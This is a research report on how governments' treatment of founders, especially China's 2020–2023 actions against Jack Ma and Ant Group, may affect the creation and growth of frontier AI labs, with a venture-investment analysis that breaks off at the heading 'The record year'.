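# Founders, the State and Frontier AI Companies in China and the West

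## Why would a government's treatment of founders matter to an AI lab?

A frontier lab is a company, or a division of one, that trains general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable in the world. Few exist, nearly all in the United States and China, and founders still run many of them. These labs need so much money, computing power and skilled staff that whoever controls a successful one becomes powerful in a field that governments regard as strategic. Governments differ in how much of that power they will leave in private hands.

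The best-known precedent came in November 2020, when Chinese regulators halted the $37 billion share sale of Ant Group, the financial technology company that Jack Ma co-founded. Fortune (2020) reported that many analysts read the decision as a reminder to Ma of who was in charge. Regulators continued to act against China's large internet companies until about 2022, a period known as the crackdown. By 2026 the question of who was in charge had reached AI labs in both China and America. In a June 2026 essay, Wang and Gewirtz described a contest between governments and ambitious companies that they thought was more acute than the race between the two countries. In their account, neither government has decided whether its frontier labs are national champions or threats to national security.

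Political risk here means the chance that a government decision will take away a founder's company, control, money or liberty. "The West" mostly means the United States, because most Western frontier labs are there.

### The companies and the authorities

China's party-state consists of the government and the Communist Party bodies that direct it. Its cabinet is the State Council. Under the council, the Cyberspace Administration of China regulates the internet, including the content of public chatbots' answers. The State Administration for Market Regulation enforces competition law, and the National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency, steers investment towards industries the leadership favours.

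Four of the six main Chinese labs are start-ups. DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades using mathematical models. Liang Wenfeng founded both. Moonshot AI, in Beijing, makes the Kimi models. Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai abroad, came out of Tsinghua University. MiniMax, in Shanghai, makes models for text, speech and video. The other two labs are part of platform companies, internet firms that connect buyers, sellers or users and set the terms between them. Alibaba, the e-commerce group that Ma co-founded, develops the Qwen models, and ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, runs the Doubao chatbot.

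On the Western side, OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, makes Claude. Google DeepMind, Google's AI division, develops Gemini. Elon Musk's lab, xAI, makes Grok. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta, Facebook's parent company, which trains its own models. Mistral, based in Paris, is the European company in the group.

### The thesis and its rival

This report tests the thesis that if a state punishes founders who grow too powerful, fewer people will build ambitious labs, and those who do will make them smaller or less visible, or build them abroad. Economists have long held a more general version of this view. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) begins from the traditional view that autocracy hinders frontier innovation, partly because the threat of expropriation weakens the incentive to innovate.

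The threat of state seizure might keep a lab small as well as deter people from starting one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a founder can stop growing the company at $5 billion, with a 10% chance that the state takes everything, or grow it to $10 billion, with a 60% chance. The smaller company is worth $4.5 billion to the founder on average and the larger one $4 billion, so the founder does better to stop. If the chance were 60% at either size, the founder would do better to keep growing ($4 billion against $2 billion), though fewer people would start a company at all. The effect on growth therefore depends on whether the risk rises with success and whether founders believe it does.

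The rival account holds that a government able to discipline founders can also steer capital and talent towards AI. On this view, the crackdown moved resources from food delivery and online shopping into technologies that Beijing wanted more. Jude Blanchette, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, said in an interview quoted by Fortune (2021), "Xi doesn't care whether people can have their meals delivered 14% faster." Investors seem to have understood Beijing's priorities. Sito, in *Private equity, spooked by Ant Group IPO suspension, eyes Chinese 'hard tech'*, described funds leaving consumer internet companies for AI, chips and new energy.

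This kind of steering began before the crackdown. Arenal, Armuña and colleagues (2025), in *Innovation Ecosystems Theory Revisited*, studied Chinese AI in 2017 and 2018 and found that governments acted as investors and customers, supplied data and chose winners, while cities were free to run their own experiments. Their survey had only 26 respondents and predates the large language models that today's labs depend on.

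Beraja and colleagues provide much harder evidence. They followed Chinese facial-recognition companies before and after each won its first contract from a police agency in an area with recent political unrest. Two years after the contract, a company was producing about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%. Companies produced more commercial software as well as more software for government, and they became three times as likely to begin exporting. Companies without contracts did not appear to suffer. The economists add that a state that needs a technology to maintain control may find it easier to promise security to the technology's makers, which would lower the risk of expropriation.

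It is doubtful how far this result applies to frontier labs. The police are a natural customer for facial recognition and hold the images its makers need, whereas a lab building a general-purpose model sells mostly to businesses and consumers. Beraja and colleagues also describe the new products as generally small inventions. The companies in the study benefited from contracts rather than from the punishment of founders, so the result supports the claim that an autocracy can promote AI but does not show that disciplining founders helps it do so.

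Both accounts could be true. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, in Project Syndicate's *Angela Huyue Zhang Says More…*, accepts that the crackdown let the state redirect investment, but judges that it did little good and badly damaged investors' confidence. Investment in platform companies would fall under either account, so a fall cannot distinguish between them. Records of how many people start AI labs, how large the labs become, who funds them and where their founders choose to live would help. Even those records would be incomplete, because they would omit the labs that people were too cautious to found.

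Some recent reporting on where founders choose to live goes against the thesis. *The returnees* (Liu, 2026) reported that a growing number of AI researchers are moving back to China. *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (CNA, 2026), a Financial Times commentary, argued that more Chinese entrepreneurs now see better prospects at home than in Silicon Valley. People who return by choice have presumably either accepted the political risk or not thought about it much. Both articles appeared before news broke in September 2026 that China had tightened its travel restrictions on AI specialists.

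### What a frontier lab needs

A lab pays for training and salaries long before its revenue covers them, so it needs investors who will wait. MacroPolo's *Are China's VCs All In on Hard Tech?* (2024) observes that venture capitalists prefer companies that grow fast and let them sell out quickly, usually through a stock-market listing or a sale to a larger firm. The Chinese state blocked Ant's listing in 2020 and the sale of the AI start-up Manus to Meta in 2026. An investor who fears a repeat will offer less money or ask for a larger share. State-backed capital, meaning investment from government funds, state-owned companies or state-controlled financial institutions, can fill the gap. But it may bring official influence, for instance through a golden share, a small state holding that carries a board seat or a veto. A rich founder can invest his own money instead. Liang led DeepSeek's June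 2026 funding round himself, which tightened his hold on the company, according to *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026).

Both Beijing and Washington can restrict a Chinese lab's supply of chips. Labs train their models on large clusters of specialised processors, and the American company Nvidia designs the most sought-after ones. Wang and Gewirtz report that Beijing has stopped Chinese companies from buying advanced Nvidia chips to favour domestic manufacturers. Washington restricts the same trade, and in November 2026 The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* described a new Commerce Department rule as part of wider pressure on Chinese developers. American export controls would bind a Chinese lab even if its founder had a perfect relationship with Beijing, so a chip shortage supports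 the thesis only to the extent that it results from political risk in China.

Chips can also be an awkward subject for a Chinese founder. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *DeepSeek pauses fundraising after founder's leaked comments go viral* that DeepSeek suspended a second funding round in July 2026 after Liang's remarks about its reliance on Nvidia and China's lag in AI spread online. Fear of an official reaction would explain the pause, but so would annoyance that a private talk with investors had become public.

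Researchers who can train a frontier model are scarce, and they can resign. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, carried a report that top talent steadily left Chinese technology companies for universities during the crackdown. This hurt the companies but perhaps not China, since those people stayed in the country. Travel restrictions keep already valuable researchers in China, but gifted students can anticipate the restrictions. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), relaying Bloomberg, suggests that specialists with global ambitions may have to choose between staying in China and leaving early in their careers. Once people need permission to leave, a low departure rate is also little evidence that they want to stay.

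Lastly, an AI lab needs freedom to pursue a distant goal. Several labs seek artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most intellectual work as well as a person, and nobody can tell investors or officials when it will arrive. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) finds that authoritarian institutions still hinder researchers from exploring new ideas, although Chinese institutions have far larger datasets in fields such as facial recognition. A government can also change a lab's plans by restricting who can use its models. According to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), Chinese officials talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu in July 2026 about limiting foreign use of the most advanced models. Such limits would hit any lab that publishes open-weight models, whose trained parameters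 anyone can download, run and modify.

Liang's conduct shows how hard it is to tell whether political risk is influencing a founder. In a leaked transcript of a meeting with investors, which DeepSeek has not confirmed as genuine, he repeatedly invokes "restraint", meaning low prices and open models in the service of a long-term goal. Feng (2026), in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's surprising philosophy revealed in leak*, adds that only a couple of photographs of him circulate online. Under the thesis, a prudent founder would behave this way after what happened to Jack Ma, but a shy man with his own fortune might do the same in any country.

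### Three kinds of political risk

Governments can harm a founder through rules that apply to everyone, discretionary action against one company, or action against a person. Founders can plan for some of these but not others.

A company can estimate in advance how much a general rule will burden it. China requires developers to register their models, and *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) counts only 546 registered AI models by March 2024, about seventy of them large language models. The paper presents these figures as a sign that strict central regulation slows innovation. It also reports that officials enforce the rules unevenly, expecting full compliance from giants such as Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba while informally allowing leeway to promising smaller firms, the "Little Giants". This leeway helps start-ups but shrinks as they grow. A rule that formally applies to all companies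 equally can therefore become riskier for a company as it expands, which makes staying small attractive.

Discretionary action against one company is harder to plan for, because the company learns what the limit was only after crossing it. Examples include the halting of Ant's listing and the case of Manus, which announced in August 2026 that it would operate independently again as its deal with Meta was unwound, according to AsiaOne's *AI startup Manus to resume independent operations as deal with Meta unwinds* (2026). An investigation can have some of the same effect before any penalty. InternetUA cites a Gizmodo report that the Cyberspace Administration was looking into DeepSeek and Moonshot over their handling of users' queries. The US government has also taken discretionary action. Wang and Gewirtz recount that, three days after Anthropic released a new model in June 2026, the government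 used an export-control directive to bar foreigners from it, and Anthropic shut off access for everyone. Export control is a general law, but the decision to use it against a single American company was discretionary.

A government can act against a founder personally as well as against the company. 黃 (2026), relaying Bloomberg in *怕都跑去美國？* for the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk, reported in September 2026 that some AI founders and senior executives need official permission to leave China, and that for some of them the requirement now covers spouses and children, even for short trips. Separate State Council rules, which took effect on 15 September, allow the authorities to stop any citizen from leaving if they have broken export-control or technology-transfer rules in a way that may endanger China's industrial or technological security. The permission requirement applies to people because of their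 work, while the State Council rules apply to any citizen accused of such a breach, so the same engineer could face both. Limited liability caps an investor's loss at the sum invested, but it does not protect a founder from either restriction.

The closest recent Western case involved an executive's job rather than his passport. Nvidia's board dismissed its chief executive, Jensen Huang, in November 2026 and reinstated him eleven days later, citing "input from senior levels of the United States government". *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a commentary on the affair, notes that President Trump later said he had felt strongly that Huang should return. The case is fair evidence that a president can influence who runs a private technology company, but it does little to show that American founders are in personal danger, since the pressure helped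 Huang and needed a board vote to take effect.

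## What did the Chinese government do to Jack Ma and Ant Group, and why?

Between November 2020 and July 2023, Chinese regulators stopped Ant Group's share sale, drafted rules that undercut its most profitable business, and fined both Ant and Alibaba. Jack Ma gave up control of Ant during this period but kept his economic interest in it. The authorities' reasons are still disputed, and other founders could draw very different lessons depending on which explanation is right.

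### How Ant made its money

Ant began as Alipay, a service that Alibaba created in 2004 so that strangers could pay each other safely online. By mid-2020 the Alipay app had more than a billion users and handled 118 trillion yuan of payments a year, according to Ant Group's prospectus of October 2020. Payments gave Ant its customers and a detailed record of their spending, but credit services brought in more revenue, 39% of the total in the first half of 2020 against 36% for payments. Consumers borrowed through Huabei, which works much like a credit card, and Jiebei, which offers larger short-term loans. Small businesses borrowed mainly through MYbank, an online bank in which Ant held 30%.

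Credit arranged through Ant stood at 2.15 trillion yuan (more than $300 billion) in June 2020. Ant's own companies held about 2% of it. About 100 partner banks, together with trust companies and investors who bought packaged loans, held the rest. Ant found the borrower, assessed the risk, suggested a credit limit and collected the repayments. The bank made its own assessment, supplied the money and paid Ant a share of the interest.

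Most of Ant's users paid interest of about 0.04% a day or less. At 0.04%, a consumer who borrowed 10,000 yuan for a year and repaid the whole sum at the end would owe 4 yuan a day in interest, or 1,460 yuan in total. That is 14.6% a year, the same as the average rate that *The Big Tech Lending Model* (Liu, Lu and Xiong, 2022) found on unsecured business loans made jointly by MYbank and a large bank.

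Ant earned about 27 billion yuan from credit in the first half of 2020, excluding interest on loans that its own companies funded. At an annual rate, this was about 2.5% of the 2.15 trillion yuan of credit outstanding, or roughly 250 yuan on a loan of 10,000. Ant's fee on this loan was probably higher, because the average includes Huabei balances, which carried no interest for up to 40 days and so earned Ant less. If the fee is 250 yuan, the bank keeps about 1,210 yuan to pay for its funds, cover defaults and make a profit. If the borrower disappears without paying anything, the bank loses 10,000 yuan and Ant loses its fee.

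Regulators disliked this arrangement because Ant gained from every extra loan and lost little from a bad one. Ant still had a reason to be careful, because a bank that lost money could stop lending through the app. The share of consumer credit more than 30 days overdue rose from about 1.5% at the end of 2019 to 3% in May 2020, during the pandemic, and then began to fall. Ant presented itself as a technology supplier, and its executive chairman, Eric Jing, told investors in the prospectus that it was "not a financial institution".

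### From the speech to the suspension

On 24 October 2020 Ma spoke at a financial summit in Shanghai in front of Chinese regulators. He said the financial and regulatory system stifled innovation, and compared the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, to "an old man's club", according to The Business Standard's *Timeline*. He also accused state banks of thinking like pawnshops. Two days later Ant set the price of its shares, and by 30 October small investors had bid a record $3 trillion for them.

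Officials responded almost immediately. *Agility Over Stability* (Zhang, 2021) describes how a newspaper affiliated with the central bank, the People's Bank of China, published three days of commentaries that rebutted Ma argument by argument. On 31 October the committee that coordinated the financial regulators, under Vice-Premier Liu He, decided that similar financial activities should face the same regulation whoever carried them out. On 2 November four regulators published draft rules for online micro-lending and summoned Ma, Jing and Ant's chief executive, Simon Hu, to a meeting. On 3 November the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing and Ant halted the Hong Kong half of the sale, two days before trading was due to start in both cities.

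The official grounds were narrow. The Shanghai Stock Exchange's *Decision to Suspend the Listing of Ant Group Co., Ltd* (2020) cited the meeting with regulators and a change in the regulatory environment, and concluded that Ant might no longer meet the conditions for listing or disclosure. This reasoning had some merit, because investors had bid based on a prospectus that described a business with very little credit risk, and the draft rules had just put that business in doubt. However, regulators had chosen when to publish those rules.

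Under the draft, an online micro-lender would have to supply at least 30% of any loan it made jointly with a bank. In the example above, Ant would put up 3,000 of the 10,000 yuan and lose that sum if the borrower defaulted. It would also earn interest on its 3,000 yuan, so the loan could still be profitable, but Ant would need far more capital. If the rule had covered all 1.73 trillion yuan of consumer credit on the platform, Ant would have had to supply about 520 billion yuan, more than the whole group's assets of 316 billion. Lending on that scale would also make Ant look like a bank, and Zhang cites an estimate that investors paid four times as much for each yuan of a technology company's earnings as for a bank's.

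Sources put the cancelled sale at between $34 billion and $37 billion, mainly because they count different shares. Ant was selling 1.67 billion shares in Hong Kong at HK$80 each, worth about $17.2 billion, and the same number in Shanghai for about the same amount. Caixin's *Regulator Squashes Rumors Banks Can't Work With Ant Group on Joint Lending* (2020) gives the total as $34.5 billion, which *Shanghai stock exchange to suspend $35 billion listing for Ant Group* (Chen and Frost, 2020) rounds up. The $37 billion figure includes extra shares that the underwriters could sell in Shanghai if demand was strong, according to TechCentral.

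### Fines and rectification

Ma disappeared from public view until 20 January 2021, when he spoke to rural teachers by video. By then the authorities had also turned to Alibaba. On 24 December 2020 the State Administration for Market Regulation began investigating the company for making merchants choose between its platforms and those of rivals. On 10 April 2021 it fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (almost $2.8 billion), and Alibaba responded by thanking the regulator. The fine was 4% of the company's 2019 sales in China, and the law allowed up to 10%. Zhang points out that the case took less than four months, whereas earlier large cases of this kind had taken years.

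Along with the fine, Alibaba had to undergo rectification, which meant changing its business under the regulator's supervision. The regulator made sixteen requests that went well beyond competition, covering matters such as data protection and dispute handling. It announced on 30 August 2024 that Alibaba had completed three years of rectification and had stopped forcing merchants to choose between platforms.

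In December 2020 financial regulators told Ant to separate payments from lending, meet strict capital requirements and become a financial holding company, which would put the whole group under the central bank's supervision. Early in 2021 banks in Zhejiang, Ant's home province, were told to cut their joint lending with it, according to The Standard's *More banks part ways with Ant*. Regulators also wanted Ant to give up sole possession of its borrower data. The NZ Herald reported that, after a struggle over control of a new joint venture, Ant accepted a compromise that gave state-owned companies from Zhejiang a majority.

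On 7 January 2023 Ant announced that Ma would give up control. He had exercised it through Hangzhou Yunbo, a small holding company that controlled 50.52% of Ant's shares via two partnerships. Ma owned only 34% of Yunbo, but an agreement with its three other owners gave him the final say. Under the new arrangement, ten people including Ma would vote independently, and Ma's share of the votes fell to about 6%. Ant said that no shareholder's economic interest had changed.

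Six months later, on 7 July 2023, regulators fined Ant and its subsidiaries 7.12 billion yuan, a little under $1 billion, including confiscated gains. They cited breaches in corporate governance, consumer protection and controls on money laundering, among other areas, and ordered Ant to close Xianghubao, a scheme in which members shared the cost of one another's medical bills. They also said they had dealt with most of the outstanding problems at the large platform companies' financial businesses and would return to normal supervision. At the same time, regulators fined Tencent's payment company about 3 billion yuan.

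Ant kept its lending business, though it lost much of its freedom to expand. Caixin's *Ant Consumer Finance Taps into Bond Market With $275 Million Debut Issue* (2025) reported that by August 2025 Ant owned half of Chongqing Ant Consumer Finance, a licensed lender that was preparing to sell 2 billion yuan of bonds under a quota approved by the central bank.

### Why did the authorities act?

Financial stability is the explanation with the most evidence, much of which predates the speech. According to Zhang, the central bank was already drafting tighter rules for financial technology companies in 2018. Caixin (2019) reported that regulators had informally told some banks to limit joint lending with companies including Ant. In July 2020 the central bank asked banks for separate figures on loans made through Huabei and Jiebei, though a person close to the central bank told Caixin (2020) that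 such surveys were routine. That September the central bank issued rules that would treat Ant as a financial holding company.

Officials also had in mind the recent collapse of many peer-to-peer lending sites, which matched small savers with borrowers and had grown with little supervision. One of them, Ezubao, defrauded more than 900,000 people of almost 50 billion yuan, and protests broke out in 34 cities. The NZ Herald reported that Ant's credit arm had helped to issue about a tenth of China's non-mortgage consumer loans, a share that surprised regulators. If Ant's loans went bad on a large scale, the central bank might have to rescue the banks that had funded them.

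How dangerous the loans really were is less clear. Liu and colleagues compared loans that MYbank and a large partner bank had made jointly with the partner's own unsecured loans, from August 2019 to December 2020. Payments were at least 30 days late on 2.6% of the joint loans, against 1.6% of the partner's regular loans and 1.1% of its online ones. The gap vanished once the economists allowed for differences between borrowers and between loans, and it did not widen during the pandemic. But MYbank put its own money into these loans and shared the losses in proportion, which is what the draft rules would have required of Ant. The study therefore says more about how Ant's risk assessment worked when the lender had something to lose than about the consumer credit that worried regulators. (Ant's research institute also helped the economists obtain their data.)

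Financial stability also doesn't explain the timing very well. Ant's loans were no riskier on 3 November than they had been weeks earlier, when the securities regulator was hurrying the listing through. Ma's speech explains the timing better. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2020, citing Chinese officials, that China's leader, Xi Jinping, had personally decided to stop the listing after Ma's remarks infuriated the leadership. No official has publicly confirmed this, but it fits the sequence of events, and it is hard to believe that the central bank's newspaper would otherwise have spent three days answering a businessman.

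Even so, the speech cannot have been the whole cause, because officials could hardly have devised detailed lending rules in the nine days after it. Zhang reads the speech as Ma's last attempt to lobby against restrictions he could already see coming. If Zhang is right, the speech was a response to the coming regulation as well as a cause of it.

Rivalry with the state banks may have strengthened the case against Ant. McGregor (2020), in *China's markets welcome homegrown tech*, reported that the sale would have valued Ant at roughly $310 billion, more than any of the four largest state banks. Ant also ran a huge money-market fund for its users' spare cash, and banks complained that it drew deposits away from them, according to the encyclopaedia article *Ant Group*. Zhang adds that some banks resented carrying the risk on joint loans while Ant took a large part of the interest, and that no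 single bank had much bargaining power. But all the large state-owned banks lent through Ant. Two days after the suspension, the banking regulator denied rumours that it would make banks stop, which suggests that many of them would not have welcomed a ban. The banks probably cared more about getting better terms from Ant than about shutting it down.

The explanation with the least public evidence concerns Ant's shareholders. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in February 2021 that Beijing had blocked the sale after an investigation showed that those who stood to profit included people linked to political families that might challenge Xi. In April it reported a second investigation, into how Ant had won approval so quickly. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and the authorities have never given ownership as a reason. An inquiry into the approval would also make sense if the leadership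 thought the securities regulator had been careless.

Regulators would most likely have restricted Ant's lending anyway, and the speech led them to do it sooner and in a far more humiliating way. Concern about Ant's lending also explains later events better than anger at Ma does. In April 2021 the financial regulators summoned thirteen companies, including Ant, and the wider crackdown reached many firms whose founders had made no such speech. The reason for the crackdown on Ant affects what founders could do about political risk. If Ma's offence was the speech, an ambitious founder could stay safe by keeping quiet, with little harm to the company, but if the trouble was that Ant had become too large in an industry where failure would hurt the state, a founder could reduce the risk only by staying smaller or choosing another industry. AI founders in 2020 could reasonably have concluded that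 the danger of growing too large applied mainly to finance and consumer platforms, since Beijing wanted more AI.

### Zhang's theory of regulatory swings

Zhang thinks Western commentators paid too much attention to Ma and too little to how China regulates. Other governments were also turning against large technology companies in 2020. In her view, China was unusual in how abruptly it moved from very lax to very harsh enforcement. She compares this to "bang-bang control" in engineering, in which a controller switches between two extreme settings, as a simple thermostat turns a heater fully on or off.

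In her explanation, the top leaders have great power but little time or expertise, so they leave most decisions to regulators, whose careers depend on pleasing them. As long as the leaders favour growth, a regulator has little to gain by attacking a successful company. Companies use this period to lobby, share ownership with well-connected people and launch products that fall between the responsibilities of different agencies. Censorship limits complaints from the public. The leaders therefore hear of a problem only when it is already serious, and they respond with a campaign.

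Each agency then has a reason to do too much, because a campaign brings it staff, money and authority. The competition bureau, which had 45 staff, expected to hire another 20 to 30. Zhang gives the central bank as an example of overreach. Its draft guidelines of January 2021 mentioned breaking up payment companies, although it had no power to enforce competition law and that law did not provide for break-ups. Companies also rarely challenge the agencies in court. In the United States, by contrast, courts can slow a regulatory swing, as when a judge dismissed two competition cases against Facebook in June 2021.

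The theory fits Ant's dealings with the state well. As late as May 2020, the government was still promising in its annual work report to be tolerant of platform companies, and the securities regulator, eager for a success on Shanghai's new technology market, fast-tracked Ant's listing. Within weeks of that help, the listing was called off. A founder in such a system cannot treat official encouragement as a promise, because it may last only until the leaders look closely at the company.

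The theory explains the trigger less well. It predicts that a campaign will follow a crisis, but Ant's borrowers had not defaulted in large numbers and the public was eager to buy its shares. The leadership seems to have acted because it feared a crisis, with the collapse of peer-to-peer lending in mind. A theory that allows for both lax and harsh periods is also hard to disprove unless it predicts when the change will come. Zhang was writing in July 2021, at the height of the campaign, and noted that earlier campaigns had often had little lasting effect. The friendlier official tone of 2023 and the end of Alibaba's rectification in 2024 look like the return to a laxer period, but a government that had simply got what it wanted would have behaved in much the same way. Economists disagree about the crackdown's measured effect on investment.

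### Founders who stepped back

Four other well-known founders gave up senior posts between July 2020 and April 2022.

| Founder | Company | Post given up | Reason he gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colin Huang | Pinduoduo, online shopping | Chief executive, July 2020; chairman, March 2021 | To do research in food and life sciences |
| Zhang Yiming | ByteDance | Chief executive, announced May 2021; chairman, later that year | He thought himself a poor manager and wanted time for long-term projects |
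| Su Hua | Kuaishou, short videos | Chief executive, October 2021 | To work on long-term strategy |
| Richard Liu | JD.com, online shopping | Chief executive, April 2022 | To work on strategy, younger managers and rural development |

None of them said that the government had influenced his decision, but a founder who feared the authorities would be unlikely to say so. The timing suggests that the government may have played a part, since three of the four left the top job within eighteen months of Ant's suspension and Huang gave up his chairmanship in the same period. There is also evidence against this. Huang stepped down as chief executive almost four months before Ma's speech, and Liu had begun to leave posts at JD.com's subsidiaries in early 2020. Ma had retired as Alibaba's chairman in 2019, when relations with the government were much better. American founders were stepping down too,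 including Jeff Bezos, who left his post as Amazon's chief executive in July 2021.

The roles and shares these founders kept may be more informative than their statements. Zhang Yiming, Su and Liu stepped down as chief executives but kept shares that gave them great influence over their companies, and Su and Liu stayed on as chairmen. Huang also gave up the extra votes attached to his shares. If the first three were protecting themselves, they did so by becoming less visible rather than by giving up power. That would support the thesis's claim about visibility, but these departures are weak evidence that the crackdown made established founders give up control.

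### Ma and Ant in 2026

Ma spent much of 2021 and 2022 abroad, including a long stay in Japan, and returned to China in March 2023. He took up academic posts in Tokyo and Hong Kong, and in February 2025 he attended a symposium that Xi held for private entrepreneurs. In September 2025, Bloomberg reported that he was more involved in Alibaba than at any time in the previous five years. He has not regained control of Ant. He gave up most of his votes but kept his economic interest, so The Business Times' *Jack Ma-backed Ant Group set for high-stakes overhaul of billion-user Alipay* (June 2026) could still reasonably describe the company as backed by him.

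Ant has not listed. Its change of control in 2023 started a new waiting period, because stock exchanges want a company to be under stable control before it sells shares to the public. Caixin's *Ant Group Has Passed Hong Kong IPO Waiting Period* (2025) reported that the period had ended in Hong Kong and that Ant was considering a separate listing there for Ant International, its Singapore-based overseas payments business. Overseas revenue had grown from 5% of the group's total in 2020 to about 20%.

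In the summer of 2026, parts of the group began raising money from outside investors. Ant International completed a round of about $1.2 billion in July and could list in Hong Kong before the end of the year, according to *蚂蚁分拆融资启幕* in the Chinese business magazine Caijing (2026). Ant's database, business-technology and robotics companies were also looking for investors. A person close to Ant told the magazine that it was too early to discuss listings. Ant's valuation had fallen 73%, from 2.1 trillion yuan just before the cancelled share sale to 567 billion in 2023. Regulation was probably not the only cause, since investors had also lost enthusiasm for Chinese internet companies.

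Ant has become an AI developer. Shi reports in a 2026 article for the magazine of the Cheung Kong Graduate School of Business that Ant spent 35 billion yuan on AI research and development in 2025, up from 21 billion in 2023, and has released very large open models. Payments and finance still fund this work, and the spending is reducing Ant's profit. Its contribution to Alibaba's profit fell by 79% in the first quarter of 2026. Ant's move into AI is consistent with the crackdown having pushed companies towards technologies that Beijing preferred, but technology companies everywhere were moving into AI by then. Several investors also told Caijing that the dominance of AI and advanced manufacturing in the Chinese market may leave little room for financial technology.

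## Did the crackdown reduce investment in new technology companies?

During the first year of the crackdown, investors backed fewer start-ups than they otherwise would have in the industries where Alibaba, Tencent and the other big platform companies were strongest. They became more active in other industries, and total venture funding in China reached a record in 2021. Funding then fell for three years before recovering strongly in 2026. It is hard to say how much of the fall was due to the crackdown, because the pandemic, a weakening economy and American restrictions also hurt Chinese start-ups in the same period.

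### The industries closest to the platforms

The best evidence on the first year comes from *Antitrust Platform Regulation and Entrepreneurship* (Rong, Sokol and colleagues, 2025), which studies what happened after China's competition guidelines for platform companies took effect on 7 February 2021. The guidelines restricted practices such as forcing merchants to sell on only one platform, and made it harder for the largest companies to buy stakes in smaller ones.

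The economists followed 168 industries from February 2020 to January 2022. They classed 41 as exposed because at least one of six companies already had a strong presence there, through its main business, a subsidiary or a stake in a large firm. The six were Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, JD.com, the ride-hailing firm DiDi and the delivery firm Meituan. The exposed industries included online shopping, payments, games and tutoring. The other 127 served as a comparison.

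The method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change in the exposed industries with the change in the comparison industries. Suppose both groups begin with 100 deals a month and the comparison industries rise to 110. The economists assume that the exposed industries would also have reached 110 without the guidelines. If the guidelines reduced deals by 22.66%, the exposed industries would end up at about 85. The method measures the gap of 25 deals between 85 and 110, rather than the fall of 15 from the starting level.

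Monthly investments in the exposed industries fell by 22.66% relative to the comparison industries, and the number of new companies fell by 17.37%. Most of the decline was in early-stage funding. In a summary of the study, *When Platform Antitrust Chills Entrepreneurship*, the economists add that investors did not seem to have simply moved their money abroad. New companies in the exposed industries also became less likely to resemble the big platforms. The thesis predicts this avoidance, although founders might also avoid copying Alibaba because its business had become less profitable.

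The averages in an earlier version of the study, *Antitrust Platform Tech Regulation and Competition*, do not suggest that investment collapsed, although the relative figures are easy to misread that way.

| Monthly average per industry | Year before the guidelines | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investments, exposed industries | 3.43 | 3.08 | −10% |
| Investments, comparison industries | 3.84 | 5.18 | +35% |
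| New companies, exposed industries | 5.91 | 2.90 | −51% |
| New companies, comparison industries | 5.84 | 3.93 | −33% |

The drop in investments in the exposed industries was too small to distinguish from chance. The gap between them and the other industries came mainly from a boom in the others. Judging by the averages, investments rose by about a quarter across all 168 industries, even though the economists left out the six platforms' own investments and sixteen industries that the government favoured under its Made in China 2025 plan. The number of new companies fell in both groups, but this finding is less reliable because databases often take a long time to add young firms.

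A boom in the comparison industries could also make the method overstate the crackdown's effect on the exposed ones. If an investor who would have backed a shopping app backed a factory-software company instead, the exposed group loses a deal and the comparison group gains one, so the gap between them grows by two deals although only one has moved. The averages in the table allow a rough check. Had the exposed industries grown as fast as the others, they would have received about 50% more investments than they did, which puts the shortfall at 33%. (The published estimate is lower because the economists used logarithms, which give the busiest industries less weight.) If every missing deal had moved to the other group, the shortfall would be 28%. Most of the estimated effect on the exposed industries would remain, but the crackdown would not have reduced the total number of investments in China's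 start-ups.

Rong and colleagues tested whether state-favoured industries changed the result by adding the sixteen back to the comparison group. If chips and robotics had attracted most of the money that left the platform industries, this should have made the gap wider. It became slightly narrower, with the effect on investments going from about 23% to 21%. (The working paper gives the first figure as 26.73%, but that is a difference in logarithms, which corresponds to a fall of about 23%.)

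The size of the effect also depends on whether one counts investors or deals. The economists counted each investor in a deal separately, and the average deal had two or three. When they counted deals instead, the effect was about 17%, so part of the decline came from fewer investors joining each deal.

### Could something else explain the gap?

The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. When the economists repeated the calculation 500 times, each time with 41 industries picked at random, the average effect was close to zero. The result also hardly changed when they compared the exposed industries with others whose companies had similar business descriptions.

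It is harder to show that the guidelines were responsible. Regulators had halted Ant's listing in November 2020 and begun investigating Alibaba in December, yet investment in the two groups of industries did not diverge significantly until February. This suggests that investors reacted more to the guidelines than to the earlier actions against Ant and Alibaba. But a venture deal can take months to negotiate, so an investor who lost confidence in November might have completed deals already under way, and the withdrawal would not have appeared in the data until February. The fines that followed the guidelines would also have affected investment. The estimate is best read as the effect of the whole campaign on industries near the platforms.

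Restrictions on private tutoring explain some of the fall in new companies. In July 2021 the government severely restricted the industry, in which the platforms had invested heavily. Excluding education companies reduces the effect on new companies from about 17% to 14% but barely changes the effect on investments.

New data laws are a less convincing explanation. The Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law took effect in September and November 2021, but the economists found the investment gap even when they looked only at the six months to July. Investors could, however, have anticipated the laws. Liu, Sengstschmid and Dou (2024) chose not to study either law in *The Short-Run Effects of the Cybersecurity Law on Venture Capital Investment* because they thought the pandemic and geopolitical tension would distort the results.

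The same worry applies to Rong and colleagues' study. Its "before" year began in February 2020, when the pandemic was forcing people to shop, study and play at home. Investors may have expected online services to grow more slowly once people could go out again. The two groups of industries followed similar trends before February 2021, which is reassuring, but that year was exceptional, and the trends might have diverged afterwards even without the crackdown.

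### The record year

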